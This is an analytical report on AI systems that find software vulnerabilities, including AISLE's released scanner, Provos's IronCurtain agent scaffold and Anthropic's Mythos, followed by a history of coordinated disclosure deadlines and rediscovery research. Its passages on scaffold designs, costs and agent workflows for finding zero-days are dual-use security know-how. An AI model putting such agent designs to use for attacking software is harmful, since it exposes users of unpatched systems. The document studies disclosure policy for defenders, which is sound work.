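In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found serious flaws in widely used software, and limited access to it. AISLE had been running its own AI system for finding and fixing such flaws since mid-2025. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort, the company's founder and chief scientist, argued that the system around the model matters more than the model. This conclusion also favors AISLE, whose business is such a system.

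Fort took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, isolated the relevant code and gave it to eight cheap models, most of them open-weight. All eight detected a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. On a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system, one model recovered the full reasoning, a second recovered part of it and a third labelled the code robust. AISLE published the full transcripts, including the prompts, but kept its commercial system private.

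Mythos started from a whole codebase, while Fort gave the small models the faulty function, often with a hint about what to consider. This arguably did the hardest part for them. Fort acknowledged this in the original post and described the results as an upper bound on what the models would do alone. He added that a good scaffold narrows the search in the same way, but the experiment didn't test whether a scaffold could do so with models this cheap.

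A second problem emerged within two days, when a reader, Chase Brower, gave one of the small models the repaired version of the FreeBSD code and the model still reported a flaw. Fort then ran the models on both versions, usually three times each. Every model found the flaw in the faulty code every time. On the repaired code, only one model was right in all three runs, and three were wrong in all three. A model that reports a flaw in both versions has shown little ability to tell them apart, so the original score of eight out of eight was less impressive than it looked. Fort added these results to the post and argued that they showed why the surrounding system has to filter out errors.

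About a week after Anthropic's announcement, AISLE released nano-analyzer, a deliberately crude system of this kind. Fort's *System Over Model* describes it as a single Python file of roughly 1,700 lines. For every source file, a cheap model writes a short security briefing, uses it to look for flaws, and reviews each suspected flaw several times to weed out mistakes. The model doesn't run code or choose where to look next. AISLE used it to scan the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, with OpenAI's smallest model. Hundreds of reports survived the review, and AISLE examined the 30 to 40 highest-ranked ones more closely. Several were real bugs, and a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one. Model fees totaled less than $100 for this scan, a similar scan of OpenBSD, and all the benchmarks combined.

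AISLE let anyone download the scanner immediately, but reported possible security flaws privately to the maintainers of the affected software. For one of these, a memory error about 26 years old, AISLE published only a cryptographic fingerprint of its write-up, which will let it prove later that it had the document at the time.

Fort said he released the scanner, nano-analyzer, because hiding tools that find flaws doesn't make software safer, whereas giving them to maintainers does. AISLE still keeps its own best tool private. Fort writes that nano-analyzer would probably miss many of the flaws AISLE had found earlier, including most of those in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. He doesn't explain why AISLE hasn't released the better system, but he calls the system the "moat" in AI security, meaning a company's protection from competitors, which is reason enough for a business to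 keep it private.

The scanner was public, so outsiders could test it. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran it with two open-weight models on the roughly 50 files of the FreeBSD subsystem that contained the showcase flaw. The first run, with a model from Google's Gemma family, produced 30 findings. The researcher checked all 30 against the code and found only one real defect, which was unrelated to the showcase flaw. The second model flagged the showcase flaw, but the scanner's review stage discarded the finding.

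Both misses were partly bad luck. On repeated scans of the faulty file, the Gemma model found the flaw 17 times out of 17, and in repeated reviews the other model kept it 11 times out of 14. False alarms were a more persistent problem, so the researcher added a stage that checks whether an attacker could reach the suspected flaw. This cut the 30 findings to five. When given a correct report of the showcase flaw, the new stage kept it five times out of five. All of this cost about $12. The researcher published the new stage too. AISLE's openness therefore led to a better estimate of what the scanner could do, and to a better scanner that anyone can use, including attackers.

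### Provos's open framework

Niels Provos reviewed the code that contained the OpenBSD flaw and added that code to the system in 1998. In *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model*, posted on April 29, 2026, he set out to show that a good scaffold could find such flaws with models that anyone can use. APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, later republished the post.

His scaffold runs on IronCurtain, an open-source framework. A coordinating agent decides which specialist to call next. It reads only a journal in which the specialists record what they have tried and learned, never the code under investigation. Each specialist starts with an empty context window and catches up by reading files on disk. To test a suspected flaw, the agents must also write a program that triggers it.

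The first trial only partly succeeded. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 identified the OpenBSD flaw by reading the code but did not demonstrate it, and Provos had to steer a stronger model, Opus 4.6, to a working demonstration. He had also pointed the agents at code he knew to be faulty, so the trial is open to the same objection as Fort's first experiment. The later investigations are better evidence. After Provos revised the prompts and the journal, the workflow found previously unreported vulnerabilities and other significant bugs in four widely used open-source projects. Humans occasionally helped to confirm and assess them.

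An investigation of a medium-sized codebase took about 10 million tokens, which cost $150 with Opus and $30 with Sonnet. Provos also ran the same scaffold with GLM 5.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, and the model found an 18-year-old flaw in a widely used library. GLM 5.1 used 27 million tokens per run on average, but its lower token price kept the cost close to Sonnet's. Provos ran it on Z.AI's servers. A smaller model that might have fitted on an ordinary workstation couldn't complete the workflow.

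Provos concludes that finding flaws is "an orchestration problem, not a frontier-model problem". His results show that the scaffold and a widely available model are enough for some discoveries, but not how much the scaffold contributed, because he doesn't report how the same models did on the same projects with a plain scaffold.

Like AISLE, Provos released the tool but withheld the details of the bugs. He reported the flaws to the maintainers and did not name the projects while they prepared fixes. Neither of his posts mentions telling an AI lab or an evaluator about the scaffold in advance. He argued that well-resourced attackers already hunt for flaws with similar systems, and that earlier security tools such as Metasploit had also raised fears of misuse before defenders came to use them. He hoped IronCurtain would help defenders find and patch flaws before automated attacks caught up.

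By August Provos was less hopeful about patching. In *The day after the zero-days*, Provos (2026) writes that the discovery of flaws now grows with spending on AI while organisations install patches no faster than before, so defenders can't win by patching quickly. He recommends controls that limit what an attacker can do after finding any flaw, such as blocking outgoing connections from servers by default and letting only approved programs run. This weakens his first argument for openness, because a tool that finds flaws faster than people can fix them may help attackers more than defenders. He now relies mainly on the assumption that any motivated adversary already has an equivalent tool. That is plausible, given how many groups were building similar systems, but he offers no direct evidence of what attackers have.

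Eight days after his post, 0sec's *orchestration, not frontier* (2026) listed four features that the makers of pwnkit, an open-source hacking agent, planned to borrow from him: the journal, workflows written as plain configuration files, a workflow for reviewing C and C++ code, and clear reporting of costs. They estimated that the journal would take three to five days to build, plus testing. They also noted that pwnkit already confirmed each finding by exploiting it a second time, and that the developer of another agent, BoxPwnr, had independently arrived at much the same journal design.

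### Did withholding delay anyone?

Withholding details of the simplest agents probably delayed very few people. Broadley matched most of ARC Evals' results with standard parts and a few hours of work on the prompt. Fang and colleagues emphasized how easy their agent was to build, which weakens the case for keeping part of it secret. Anyone who wanted to copy it had the list of tools, the name of the framework and the general content of the prompt, and only needed to write about two pages of instructions.

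By 2026, several people were also thinking of more elaborate designs at the same time. Fort describes Anthropic's scaffold for Mythos as very close to what AISLE and others had already built. If Provos had kept IronCurtain private, BoxPwnr's journal would still have been available, and an attacker would have had a somewhat less polished design and perhaps a delay of a few weeks.

AISLE's private system may be an exception. The company's free scanner uses the same general approach but, according to Fort, misses much of what the private system finds. A year of tuning and security expertise is probably harder to recreate than a secret that can be described in a paragraph, and there is no public record of anyone trying to match the private system.

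The record also over-represents cases where secrecy failed. Broadley wrote about succeeding, but somebody who tried to copy the Illinois agents and gave up would probably not have said so, and neither would a criminal who succeeded. Anyone who found a technique and told no one would be missing too. The cases can show that some withheld techniques were easy to recreate, but not how many attackers secrecy slowed down in other cases.

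### What withholding cost in verification

It is easier to see how withholding details hindered verification, most of all with the Illinois group's first paper. Rohlf wrote two and a half pages of reasoning about what the agent might have done, when a look at its logs could have settled the question. According to Fang and colleagues, OpenAI had asked them to withhold only the prompts. Transcripts of the runs with the prompts removed would have shown whether the agent worked out its attacks or downloaded them, and would have added little danger for the 11 flaws for which Rohlf had found public exploits.

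Rohlf worried that dramatic results reported without data would persuade people that AI models were dangerous for cybersecurity and needed controls. He also wrote in 2024 that there was little evidence that AI could find complex or novel flaws, but discoveries in 2026 have since provided that evidence. His complaint about verification still holds, because later successes by other agents can't show what the 91-line agent did.

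AISLE's first headline result was also misleading, but anyone could try the code and prompts, and a reader exposed the weakness within two days. Because the scanner was public, clearbluejar could repeat the runs to tell bad luck from real failure, which a reader with only a published score can't do.

Provos's case falls in between. Anyone can run his scaffold, but nobody outside the affected projects can check the flaws he reported until the maintainers publish their advisories. The reason for that secrecy disappears once users have a patch, but no patch would remove the reason for withholding the Illinois group's prompts.

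Finders have used two compromises. ARC Evals and Fang and colleagues offered withheld material on request, which allows some checking but lets the finder choose who checks. AISLE used a fingerprint, which reveals nothing to attackers and can later be used to establish who found a flaw and when. A finder could fingerprint a scaffold's code, prompts and logs in the same way. Rohlf, however, wanted to know whether the agent had done what the paper described, and a fingerprint would not have shown that, because it proves only that a document existed.

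## How do security researchers disclose software vulnerabilities?

Security researchers have had written rules for disclosing software flaws since 2000, while people who build hacking scaffolds have had to make up their own rules for releasing them. Most researchers now practise coordinated disclosure, which means reporting a flaw first to the vendor, the company or project responsible for the software. AISLE and Provos did this with the flaws their scaffolds found. For years the best-known deadlines for publishing were 45 and 90 days. In November 2026, teams at Google and Anthropic announced that they would cut theirs to as little as 30 days, because AI has made it easier for attackers to find the same flaws and to turn patches into attacks.

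### The dispute over full disclosure

In the early years of computer networks, someone who found a flaw usually told only the vendor. From 1988 they could also tell CERT, now the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT checked reports, alerted vendors and published the details once a fix was available. According to Schneier (2001), a cryptographer who had founded a security company, this meant that a vendor that never produced a fix faced no publicity. He wrote that many flaws went unfixed for years and that some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to publish.

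Frustrated researchers began posting flaws on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq, sometimes with an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to attack. The press reported the flaws and vendors hurried to release patches, but attackers also read the lists.

Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called publishing step-by-step instructions for exploiting flaws "information anarchy". In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001) pointed to five recent worms (programs that spread themselves from computer to computer), including Code Red and Nimda. All five attacked flaws for which people had published such instructions, and some reused the published code and even its file names. Culp argued that the need to put pressure on vendors couldn't excuse this, because vendors had released patches before the worms appeared, in some cases a year before. He added that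 publication hadn't persuaded users to install the patches, and that administrators didn't need the instructions to protect their systems, just as nobody needs to know how to cause a headache to take an aspirin. He wanted researchers to keep describing which products a flaw affected, what damage it could do and how to protect against it, but to leave out the instructions for exploiting it. He expected that skilled attackers would still write worms, but that novices would find it harder.

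Schneier replied the next month with an idea he called the window of exposure. A graph of the idea would show the danger from one flaw over time. The danger rises as more people learn of the flaw, and jumps when somebody writes an exploit that unskilled people can use. A patch reduces the danger, though never to zero, since many people don't install patches. The aim is to minimize the total area under the curve. Keeping the flaw secret is meant to keep the curve low, while publishing it is meant to shorten the curve by forcing a fix.

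He thought publication worked better, partly because the researcher who reports a flaw may not be the first to find it. Attackers sometimes knew of a flaw months or years before the vendor did, and in those cases silence only kept the victims uninformed. He also defended publishing the details, because vendors dismissed vague reports as unreal and reports without code as theoretical. He accused Microsoft of doing both. Demonstration code also let outsiders check whether a patch worked.

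Schneier and Culp disagreed less than their language suggests. Schneier wanted researchers to give the vendor a few weeks' notice, and he agreed with Culp that distributing easy-to-use exploits was irresponsible and possibly criminal. He also opposed publishing flaws in systems such as air traffic control, where a fix is difficult and an attack could do serious harm. The full disclosure he defended was therefore close to coordinated disclosure with a firm deadline. They still disagreed about demonstration code and whether a vendor could delay publication indefinitely.

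Culp had good evidence that worm writers copied published exploits, but it doesn't show how many could have written their worms without them. Schneier relied on his own observation that vendors had become much more responsive, and gave no figures.

### Deadlines and the finder's leverage

By the time of this exchange, others had begun to write down a compromise. In June 2000 a researcher using the name rain forest puppy posted *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure* (2000) to Bugtraq, explaining that vendors kept complaining they "were never given a chance" to respond. A second version followed in October, after more than 400 suggestions from readers. *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0* (rain forest puppy, 2000) gave a vendor five working days to reply and then required an update at least every five days. If the vendor went silent, the finder could publish. It set no deadline for the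 fix, because the aim was to make vendors talk to finders, and a cooperative vendor could expect more time.

In the same month, Hernan (2000), in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, announced that CERT/CC would stop waiting for fixes and publish vulnerabilities 45 days after the initial report, even if the vendor had no patch. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* says 45 days is already hard for a large organisation to meet, so a shorter limit wouldn't help much. It also says CERT/CC doesn't simply wait because, if no responsible body publishes, finders feel they have to do it themselves to make the vendor act. CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the fix means changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system.

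Google's researchers had much the same experience as CERT. For over a decade they let vendors choose when flaws were disclosed, and many fixes took more than six months while some never came, according to Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. The team adopted a 90-day deadline. From 2021, if a vendor released a fix within the deadline, the team waited 30 days after the release before publishing the details, so that users could install the patch. For a fix released on day 88, the details came out on day 118. If there was no fix by day 90, Project Zero published then, though it could wait up to 14 more days for a vendor that had committed to a patch in that time. Flaws that attackers were already using had a deadline of seven days.

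A deadline gives the finder leverage. Without one, it is often easiest for the vendor to wait, because a fix takes its engineers' time while users bear most of the risk of delay. Once there is a date, a vendor that waits knows its customers will soon read about an unpatched flaw and learn how long the company had to fix it. The finder no longer has to convince the vendor that the matter is urgent. The Illinois group apparently set OpenAI no deadline, so OpenAI faced no such pressure.

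The vendor also has to believe that the finder will publish. When Project Zero counted, it had extended the deadline for only 10 of 2,103 issues. One extension was for Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that it published 216 days after reporting them. If a vendor refuses to fix a reported flaw or denies that it is one, Project Zero publishes the details, so the vendor can't dismiss a report and still keep it secret.

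By July 2025, Project Zero had published 95 of 2,131 vulnerabilities without a patch, and vendors had fixed the other 95.5% in time. Vendors would have fixed some of these within 90 days anyway, so the percentage overstates the deadline's effect. One vendor's response time fell by 40% over seven years, which is slightly better evidence. But Project Zero understands that some vendors prioritized its reports over those without a deadline, so part of the improvement may have come at the expense of other finders' reports. It is even harder to tell how much deadlines reduce attacks.

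### One report from discovery to publication

Suppose a finder discovers that a specially made image file can take over any program that opens it with a popular image library. The steps below are roughly those CERT/CC sets out for cases it coordinates.

A researcher who finds a vulnerability looks for the vendor's security contact and sends a technical description, ideally with code that reproduces the problem. If the vendor listed no contact, RFPolicy suggested trying addresses such as "security@" followed by the vendor's domain. An automatic reply didn't count as an acknowledgement under the policy. If nobody answers, or the researcher wants help, CERT/CC can take over communication with the vendor.

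The next step is triage, in which someone checks that the flaw is real and decides how much attention it deserves. CERT/CC turns down some valid reports because the flaws are minor or because it lacks the staff.

Vendors and security teams commonly rate severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The base score combines how easily an attacker can use the flaw with how much damage it can do. Ease depends, for example, on whether the attack works over a network, whether the attacker needs an account, and whether a user has to do something first. Under version 3.1, the image flaw could score 8.8 ("high") if a user has to open the file, or 9.8 ("critical") if a server opens such files automatically. The base score doesn't measure how likely an attack is.

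The finder, the vendor and the coordinator then agree on an embargo. CERT/CC usually proposes publishing 45 days after it first tries to reach the vendor, but the date is negotiable. It sets its own publication date, but it considers the finder the owner of the information, free to publish at any time, so the embargo depends largely on trust.

During the embargo the vendor writes and tests a fix, sometimes with the finder's help. This help can matter because Project Zero has seen several first patches that were incomplete or introduced another vulnerability. The vendor and CERT/CC also try to share the patch privately with "downstream" vendors, in this case the makers of programs that include the image library.

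Before publication, the flaw gets a Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) identifier, which consists of a year and a number, as in CVE-2016-7613. The identifier lets an administrator see that a vendor's notice, a scanning tool and a news story all refer to the same flaw. Some vendors have authority to assign identifiers for their own products, and CERT/CC prefers that they do. Otherwise, CERT/CC assigns one itself.

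One or two weeks before the agreed date, CERT/CC shares a draft of its advisory, the public notice that explains the problem and how to get the patch. The vendor and the finder typically publish their own advisories on the same day. The flaw then enters the CVE List and the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US government runs. If the vendor never replied, CERT/CC tries to warn downstream vendors, reminds the original vendor and publishes anyway.

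Two international standards cover the vendor's side of this process. ISO/IEC 29147 (2018) gives guidance on receiving reports and publishing information about fixes. ISO/IEC 30111 (2019) covers how the vendor investigates a report and repairs the product between those two steps.

### When many vendors share one flaw

In October 2001, a research group in Oulu, Finland, found flaws in software that handles SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment. According to Schneier's newsletter Crypto-Gram, the flaws affected hundreds of products, from operating systems to digital cameras, and the group decided not to publish at first. Cases like this are hard because one vendor's patch can show attackers how to exploit the flaws in other vendors' products. The vendors therefore need to release their patches on the same date, but when more vendors are involved, a leak is more likely and the fastest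 vendors must wait longer for the slowest.

A coordinator works out who is affected by a flaw, contacts them all and negotiates when the flaw will be disclosed. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) explains that the European Union's NIS2 directive assigns some of this work to national computer security incident response teams. They must contact the organisations concerned, help people who report flaws, and negotiate timelines when a flaw affects several organisations.

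Finders and coordinators disagree about how many people to tell during an embargo. CERT/CC generally informs anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution, often including vendors whose products are unaffected, and critical infrastructure sites it believes are at risk. Project Zero refuses requests to share details early by default, because it has seen early sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent rules about who gets included. In 2001, Schneier had a related worry about CERT giving vendors 45 days but telling paying subscribers immediately.

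Large cases are hard to track because one vendor may have finished a patch while another is still checking that the flaw exists. *Designing Vultron* (Householder, 2022) proposed a formal protocol for such cases. It gives every participant three "state machines", each of which is a list of possible states and the permitted moves between them. The first tracks the participant's handling of the report, from validation through prioritisation and action to closure (Carnegie Mellon University, *Vultron Update*, 2023). The second tracks the embargo before, during and after its active period. The third records the state of the case, such as whether the vendor knows about the flaw yet. If organisations describe a case in the same terms, their systems can exchange updates without anyone having to interpret every email. Because software can't make a vendor keep a secret, CERT/CC also uses the word "protocol"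 for the behaviour it expects of the people involved.

Much of this coordination took place on VINCE, a platform that CERT/CC had hosted since 2020. In September 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which had sponsored VINCE, launched a replacement, VINCE-NT, that it runs itself. *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (French, 2026) reports that VINCE-NT has clearer reporting forms and automates part of the process of publishing advisories.

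### Earlier notice in 2025

Project Zero changed the start of its disclosure process before it changed the deadline. The team had been studying chips and their drivers, where one company writes a fix and another has to build it into a phone or computer before users can get it. Willis (2025) called the delay between these two steps the "upstream patch gap". Device makers couldn't prepare for a fix if they didn't know anyone had reported a flaw.

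From July 29, 2025, Project Zero therefore announced each report within about a week of making it. Each announcement listed the vendor, product, report date and deadline, but no technical details. For example, one entry in Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* shows only that the team reported a flaw in Apple's macOS Frameworks on October 30, 2026, with a deadline of January 28, 2027.

Willis denied that this would help attackers, since everyone already assumes that complex software contains flaws. In 2000, rain forest puppy had argued nearly the opposite, that a warning without details was futile because other researchers would then be just as likely to find the flaw. An attacker who knows only the product's name still has a lot of code to search, but this offers less protection as AI makes searching easier.

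### Shorter deadlines in 2026

The main argument for a 90-day embargo was that a flaw would probably stay secret for most of that time. If an attacker finds it on day 20, the vendor still has 70 days to fix it, but users are exposed without a warning. Project Zero had always allowed for some rediscovery, but by November 2026 it thought AI had made rediscovery much more likely. Anthropic, whose researchers use its models to find flaws in other people's software, thought so too.

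Silvanovich (2026) announced Project Zero's new policy in *Policy and Disclosure* on November 13. Three days later, Anthropic published *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), with changes that take effect on January 1, 2027.

| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero: publication after a report | 90 days, or 30 days after a timely fix | 90 days, then 60 from February 2027 and 30 from January 2028 |
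| Anthropic: high and critical flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
| Anthropic: other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Anthropic: full details after a patch | 45 days | 30 days |
| Anthropic: calling in a coordinator if a maintainer doesn't reply | 30 days | 15 days |

Project Zero also stopped giving users an extra 30 days to install a patch before it publishes the details. Attackers can find the vulnerability by comparing the software before and after a patch, and AI has made this so fast that Silvanovich recommends assuming no delay between a patch and an attack. Withholding the details once a patch is out mostly gives users a false sense of secrecy. Tom's Hardware's *Standard 90-day vulnerability disclosure policy is likely dead thanks to AI* reported one expert's warning that AI can turn a patch into an exploit in 30 minutes. Anthropic still waits after a patch before publishing details, but for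 less time than before.

Anthropic gives vendors less time to fix more serious flaws, whereas Project Zero applies the same deadline to every flaw it reports. Silvanovich makes a fair point that severity affects how much harm an attack would do but not how likely an attacker is to find the flaw. But a vendor with too few engineers still has to choose what to fix first, and Anthropic's deadlines push it towards the flaws that could do the most damage.

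Vendors warned Project Zero that suddenly shortening its disclosure deadline could harm users by exposing flaws while companies were still improving their processes. Companies might also fix the team's reports ahead of worse flaws, or decide the deadline was impossible and stop trying to meet it. Silvanovich cites these concerns as the reason for moving to 30 days in stages. CERT/CC thinks going below 45 days wouldn't help because large organisations work slowly. AI can now help write patches, but companies still have to test and distribute them, and nobody yet knows how many can do so in 30 days. Anthropic will negotiate longer periods for critical infrastructure and for flaws in technical standards.

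Anthropic admits that it left some serious flaws unpublished after its own 90-day deadline had passed, and it has given the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days. Maintainers who noticed the missed deadlines had less reason to take the 90 days seriously, and the new limits will create pressure only if Anthropic enforces them.

Public bodies have also had to adapt to the number of reports. Geller (2026), in *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach*, reports that CISA stopped issuing the roundups in September 2026 and wants to help companies decide which flaws matter most. A month earlier, the US standards agency NIST asked for ideas on modernising the NVD. In response, Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek proposed four structural changes to rebuild the wider CVE system in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*.

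Not everyone wants speed to determine the process. Writing for the software company Red Hat, Fox (2026) argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that the pace of AI can't override the need for a process built on people and trust. Government cyber agencies took a middle position in guidance quoted in TechInformed's *Cyber agencies push disclosure beyond the reporting inbox*. They wrote that "long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk" but recommended that suppliers and researchers adjust the length together. Project Zero has mostly stopped negotiating with vendors. It now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and Silvanovich writes that agreeing with vendors on whether each one is fixed was becoming unmanageable. The team will still track fixes but publish on the set date, even if the vendor says it needs longer.

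## Has coordinated disclosure worked, and where has it failed?

Coordinated disclosure has probably made vendors fix flaws sooner, but nobody has a good measure of how many attacks it prevents. Vendors patch a flaw faster once it is public, but attackers start using it at about the same time. Researchers also disagree about how long a flaw stays secret, with two 2017 studies putting the chance that someone else finds it within three months at from under 1% to about 20%. The failures are easier to document, and in most of them the trouble came from someone who knew about the flaw before the public did.

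### Why a deadline should speed up a patch

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a body such as CERT/CC choosing how long to keep a flaw secret and a vendor choosing when to release a patch. In the model, the vendor usually takes longer than is best for society because its customers bear most of the losses from delay. A shorter period of secrecy can lead the vendor to release the patch sooner.

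Suppose, using invented numbers, that delaying a patch by another week saves the vendor $300,000 in engineering costs. While the flaw is secret, the few attackers who know about it cost customers $1 million a week, and the vendor loses a tenth of that, or $100,000, in business. The vendor saves money by waiting, even though the delay costs everyone together far more than it saves. If publication would raise customers' losses to $5 million a week, the vendor's share would be $500,000, and it would do better to have a patch ready by the deadline. A vendor that expects the flaw to be published at the deadline will therefore patch it in time, which prevents the extra attacks.

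The threat of publication fails if the vendor bears too little of the harm. If it bore 5%, publication would cost it only $250,000 a week, so it would keep waiting, and customers would lose an extra $4 million a week without getting a patch any sooner. A monopolist whose customers can't leave might be in this position. Arora, Telang and Xu also found that giving the vendor more time doesn't always produce a better patch.

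*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* presents a later model that adds a hacker and users who decide whether an update is worth installing. In this model, the vendor discloses a flaw by releasing the update, and disclosure can be the best policy only if the hacker could easily find unknown flaws. This is probably because an update points the hacker to the flaw, which matters less if the hacker would soon have found it anyway. By this reasoning, AI that makes flaws easier to find strengthens the case for disclosing them.

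### Do vendors patch faster?

Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) tested how publishing a flaw affects vendors in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, using records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus. For flaws not yet patched, they estimated that publication raised the likelihood of a vendor releasing a patch on a given day nearly two and a half times. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source projects were faster than closed-source companies.

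This is better evidence than Project Zero's record of patches within its deadline, because it compares published flaws with unpublished ones. But the flaws weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, so those published early may differ from those kept private. For example, they may be easier to understand and therefore easier to fix. The study also measures what happens after publication, whereas a deadline is meant to get flaws patched before publication. And a fast patch helps only if it works and people install it.

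### What attackers do after publication

Attackers speed up too. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) used data from 11 million computers running security software made by Symantec, where both worked. They listed malicious files that exploited known flaws, then searched old download records for any that had appeared before the flaw became public. They found 18 flaws that attackers had used while the flaws were still secret, including 11 that nobody had previously known were used that early. On average, these attacks went on for 312 days before the flaw became public.

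After disclosure, the number of attacks on these flaws rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000. Among flaws that attackers first used after disclosure, exploits for 42% appeared within 30 days.

The larger multiple is easy to misread because it compares two different counts. Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads of malicious files before disclosure, and attacks detected by antivirus software afterwards. The first count misses some attacks, such as those using malware that changes its file with every copy. The second includes only attacks that the software recognised, so many of them probably did no damage. More attempts also do not necessarily mean more harm. Before disclosure, attacks using 15 of the 18 flaws had each reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers, which is consistent with attackers picking a few valuable targets that had almost no defence. Afterwards, many more people faced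 attacks, but they could install a patch or update their antivirus software.

Schneier argued in 2001 that the researcher who reports a flaw may not be the first to find it, and the 18 flaws support him. Culp's warning that publication helps attackers also holds up. The study doesn't show which effect is larger, because it doesn't measure damage or follow the same flaw under two different policies.

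Bilge and Dumitras describe another risk of disclosure, although the evidence is anecdotal. An attacker who expects a flaw to become public soon has a reason to use it while it still works. In 2011, attackers who had broken into the security company RSA sent the same malicious file to 15 organisations in the two weeks before the flaw it exploited was disclosed. A leak about an upcoming publication date could therefore prompt attacks even if it contained no technical details.

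### Does finding flaws make software safer?

Coordinated disclosure assumes that finding and fixing flaws is worthwhile. Eric Rescorla, a security engineer, questioned that in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005). Rescorla argued that if a program contains very many flaws, fixing one hardly reduces the number left for attackers. And if attackers would probably never have found that flaw, reporting it mostly helps them break into computers whose owners don't install the patch. Rescorla looked in public records for evidence that programs were running out of flaws and found little.

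Ozment and Schechter (2006) replied with a study of whether software gets better or worse with age. *Milk or Wine* traced flaws in OpenBSD, whose developers take security unusually seriously, over seven and a half years and 15 versions. Of the flaws reported in that time, 62% had been in the code since before the first version studied. Reports of these old flaws became significantly less frequent, as one would expect if fewer were left to find. The decline was slow, though, and the old flaws had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years.

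Fewer reports could also mean that fewer people were looking. A result for OpenBSD may not apply to a product whose maker adds new code faster than it checks the old. Rescorla's data covered more ordinary software but were too limited to rule out a slow decline, so the two studies don't really contradict each other. Even in OpenBSD, one flaw in code that Provos added in 1998 survived until an AI model found it in 2026.

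The second part of Rescorla's argument concerns how often attackers would have found the same flaw themselves. In 2005 Ozment counted the Microsoft security bulletins that credited more than one finder and got a rate of just under 8%. Two larger studies followed in 2017, and their results seemed to conflict.

### How often do two people find the same flaw?

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, collected 2,679 records of mostly serious flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone system Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two separate parties had reported it. The rediscovery rate was 12.7% overall, with 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. It was 3.5% for OpenSSL, but OpenSSL's records were incomplete. For example, two groups found Heartbleed, its most famous flaw, within days of each other,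 but OpenSSL credited only one.

These figures are corrected. The first version of the paper gave a rate of 15% to 20%, which The Hill reported in July 2017 in *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. Later that month, Herr and Schneier (2017) admitted in *What You See Is What You Get* that some of the Chrome duplicates came from Google's automatic testing system, or one person, reporting the same flaw twice. They also withdrew a claim about what their rates implied for flaws held by the US National Security Agency (NSA).

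In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) of the research organisation RAND studied a private stockpile of about 200 exploits for unpublished flaws, covering 14 years. A group they called BUSBY gave them the data. In a typical year, other people found and made public 5.76% of the flaws in the stockpile.

| Share of flaws found by someone else | Within three months | Within a year |
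|---|---|---|
| Chrome (Herr and colleagues) | 9.5% | 10.2% |
| Android (Herr and colleagues) | 20.2% | 21.9% |
| Private exploits (Ablon and Bogart) | 0.87% | 5.76% |

Part of the gap between the one-year rates seems to come from how they were calculated. Ablon and Bogart also estimated that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average before someone else exposes its flaw, using a model in which the risk of exposure stays constant. That implies a first-year chance of exposure of 1 − e^(−1/6.9), or about 13%, which is close to the rate for Chrome and more than twice their headline figure of 5.76%. In their data, others had exposed a quarter of the flaws within about a year and a half. The 5.76% is lower because it is the median of many yearly checks on a stockpile, and the rate varied a lot between years. The 6.9-year estimate also excludes flaws in products that nobody maintains any more, which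 outsiders have little reason to report.

The three-month gap is harder to explain away, because the same model gives a rediscovery chance of about 3.5%, still far below the rates for Chrome and Android. The two studies covered different groups of people. Many researchers look for flaws in popular browsers and phones to earn rewards, often with the same tools, so they tend to find the same flaws at around the same time. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. Ablon and Bogart suggest that people who build exploits privately look for different flaws and use different methods. They may, for example, read the code by hand where others use fuzzing, which means feeding a program junk data until it crashes.

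Neither study observed criminals. Herr and colleagues could count only people who reported a flaw before the patch came out, since there is little reason to report it afterwards, so their figures understate how many people might find it. But researchers follow each other's work, so some discoveries counted as independent may not have been. Ablon and Bogart's sample was small, and outsiders couldn't check it as they had checked the Chrome records.

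A finder who used a common tool on a popular product should expect a rediscovery rate closer to Herr and colleagues' than to RAND's. A flaw that took weeks of unusual work to find is probably less likely to be rediscovered. Both studies predate the use of AI agents to search for flaws, so today's rates are likely to be higher for both kinds of flaw.

### A vendor that goes to court

In July 2005 Michael Lynn, who worked for the security company Internet Security Systems (ISS), was due to show the Black Hat conference how an attacker could run code on Cisco's routers, which directed much of the internet's traffic. Cisco had already released a fix for the flaw Lynn used. Cisco and ISS cancelled the talk anyway, and Cisco sent people to tear the slides out of the printed conference books. Lynn resigned and gave the talk. The companies went to court the same day, and Lynn settled by agreeing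 not to spread the material further. By then, copies were already circulating online.

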